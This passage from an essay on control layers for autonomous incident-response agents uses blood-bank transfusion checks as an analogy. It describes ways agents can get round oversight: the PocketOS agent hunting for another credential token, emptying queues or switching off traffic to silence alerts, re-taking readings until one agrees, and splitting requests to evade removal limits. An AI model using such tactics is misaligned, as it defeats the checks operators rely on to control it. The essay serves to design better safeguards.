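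Habitual approval can also corrupt the evidence for giving an agent more freedom. Malik lists the rate at which people override the agent among the criteria for promoting it, so a reviewer who approves everything gives the agent a perfect score on that measure. Google's process has a similar weakness. After an incident, its software suggests what the repair was, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. Those answers become the reference data for judging the agents, so an engineer who clicks "accept" out of habit may be recording the software's guess as correct. Promotion should depend partly on cases that an independent reviewer has examined without seeing the agent's answer.

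Emergency overrides tend to spread because they save time and usually do no harm. The blood bank's override is safer than most because it gives the ward group O cells instead of skipping the check and issuing matched blood. An agent's emergency override should likewise allow more holding actions and reversible repairs, but not deletion. Each override should cover one incident, expire soon and go to a reviewer the next day. If one team accounts for most overrides, the normal check may be too slow for that team's work, a problem that reprimands won't fix.

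Overriding a check can also make later checks unreliable. *Mismatched transfusion of 8 AB0-incompatible units of packed red blood cells* describes a woman with severe internal bleeding whose two tubes of blood reached the laboratory together and tested as group A. Staff skipped the bedside test for the first two units because she was in critical condition. The test before the next four units also showed group A, perhaps because she had already received group A cells. Similarly, an agent that has already copied data from a damaged database into another will find that the two match.

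A check can also stay in use after it is no longer needed. Geaghan attributes the persistence of re-runs to "training, habit, and tradition" and says laboratories presented them as a sign of conscientious work. If the control layer records which error each confirmation is meant to catch, an engineer can later see whether that error still occurs.

An agent may also treat the check as an obstacle, even without any hostile aim. If its instructions or training reward closing incidents quickly, getting around a slow check is one way to succeed. The PocketOS agent responded to a credential problem by looking for another token. *Incident-Arena* hides its tests from the agents to catch shortcuts such as emptying a work queue, granting overly broad permissions or switching off traffic, any of which might silence an alert. It also verifies that protected data and safeguards are intact after the repair,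 which a live control layer could do as well.

A subtler shortcut is to keep taking readings until one agrees. Suppose an alert is false, and each additional reading has a 10% chance of wrongly supporting it. With five independent readings to choose from, the chance that at least one supports the alert is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

The agent should have to specify which second reading it will use before it sees the result, and the control layer should record every reading, including conflicting ones. The control layer also needs to count related requests together. Otherwise, an agent limited to removing three servers at a time can remove twelve by making four requests.
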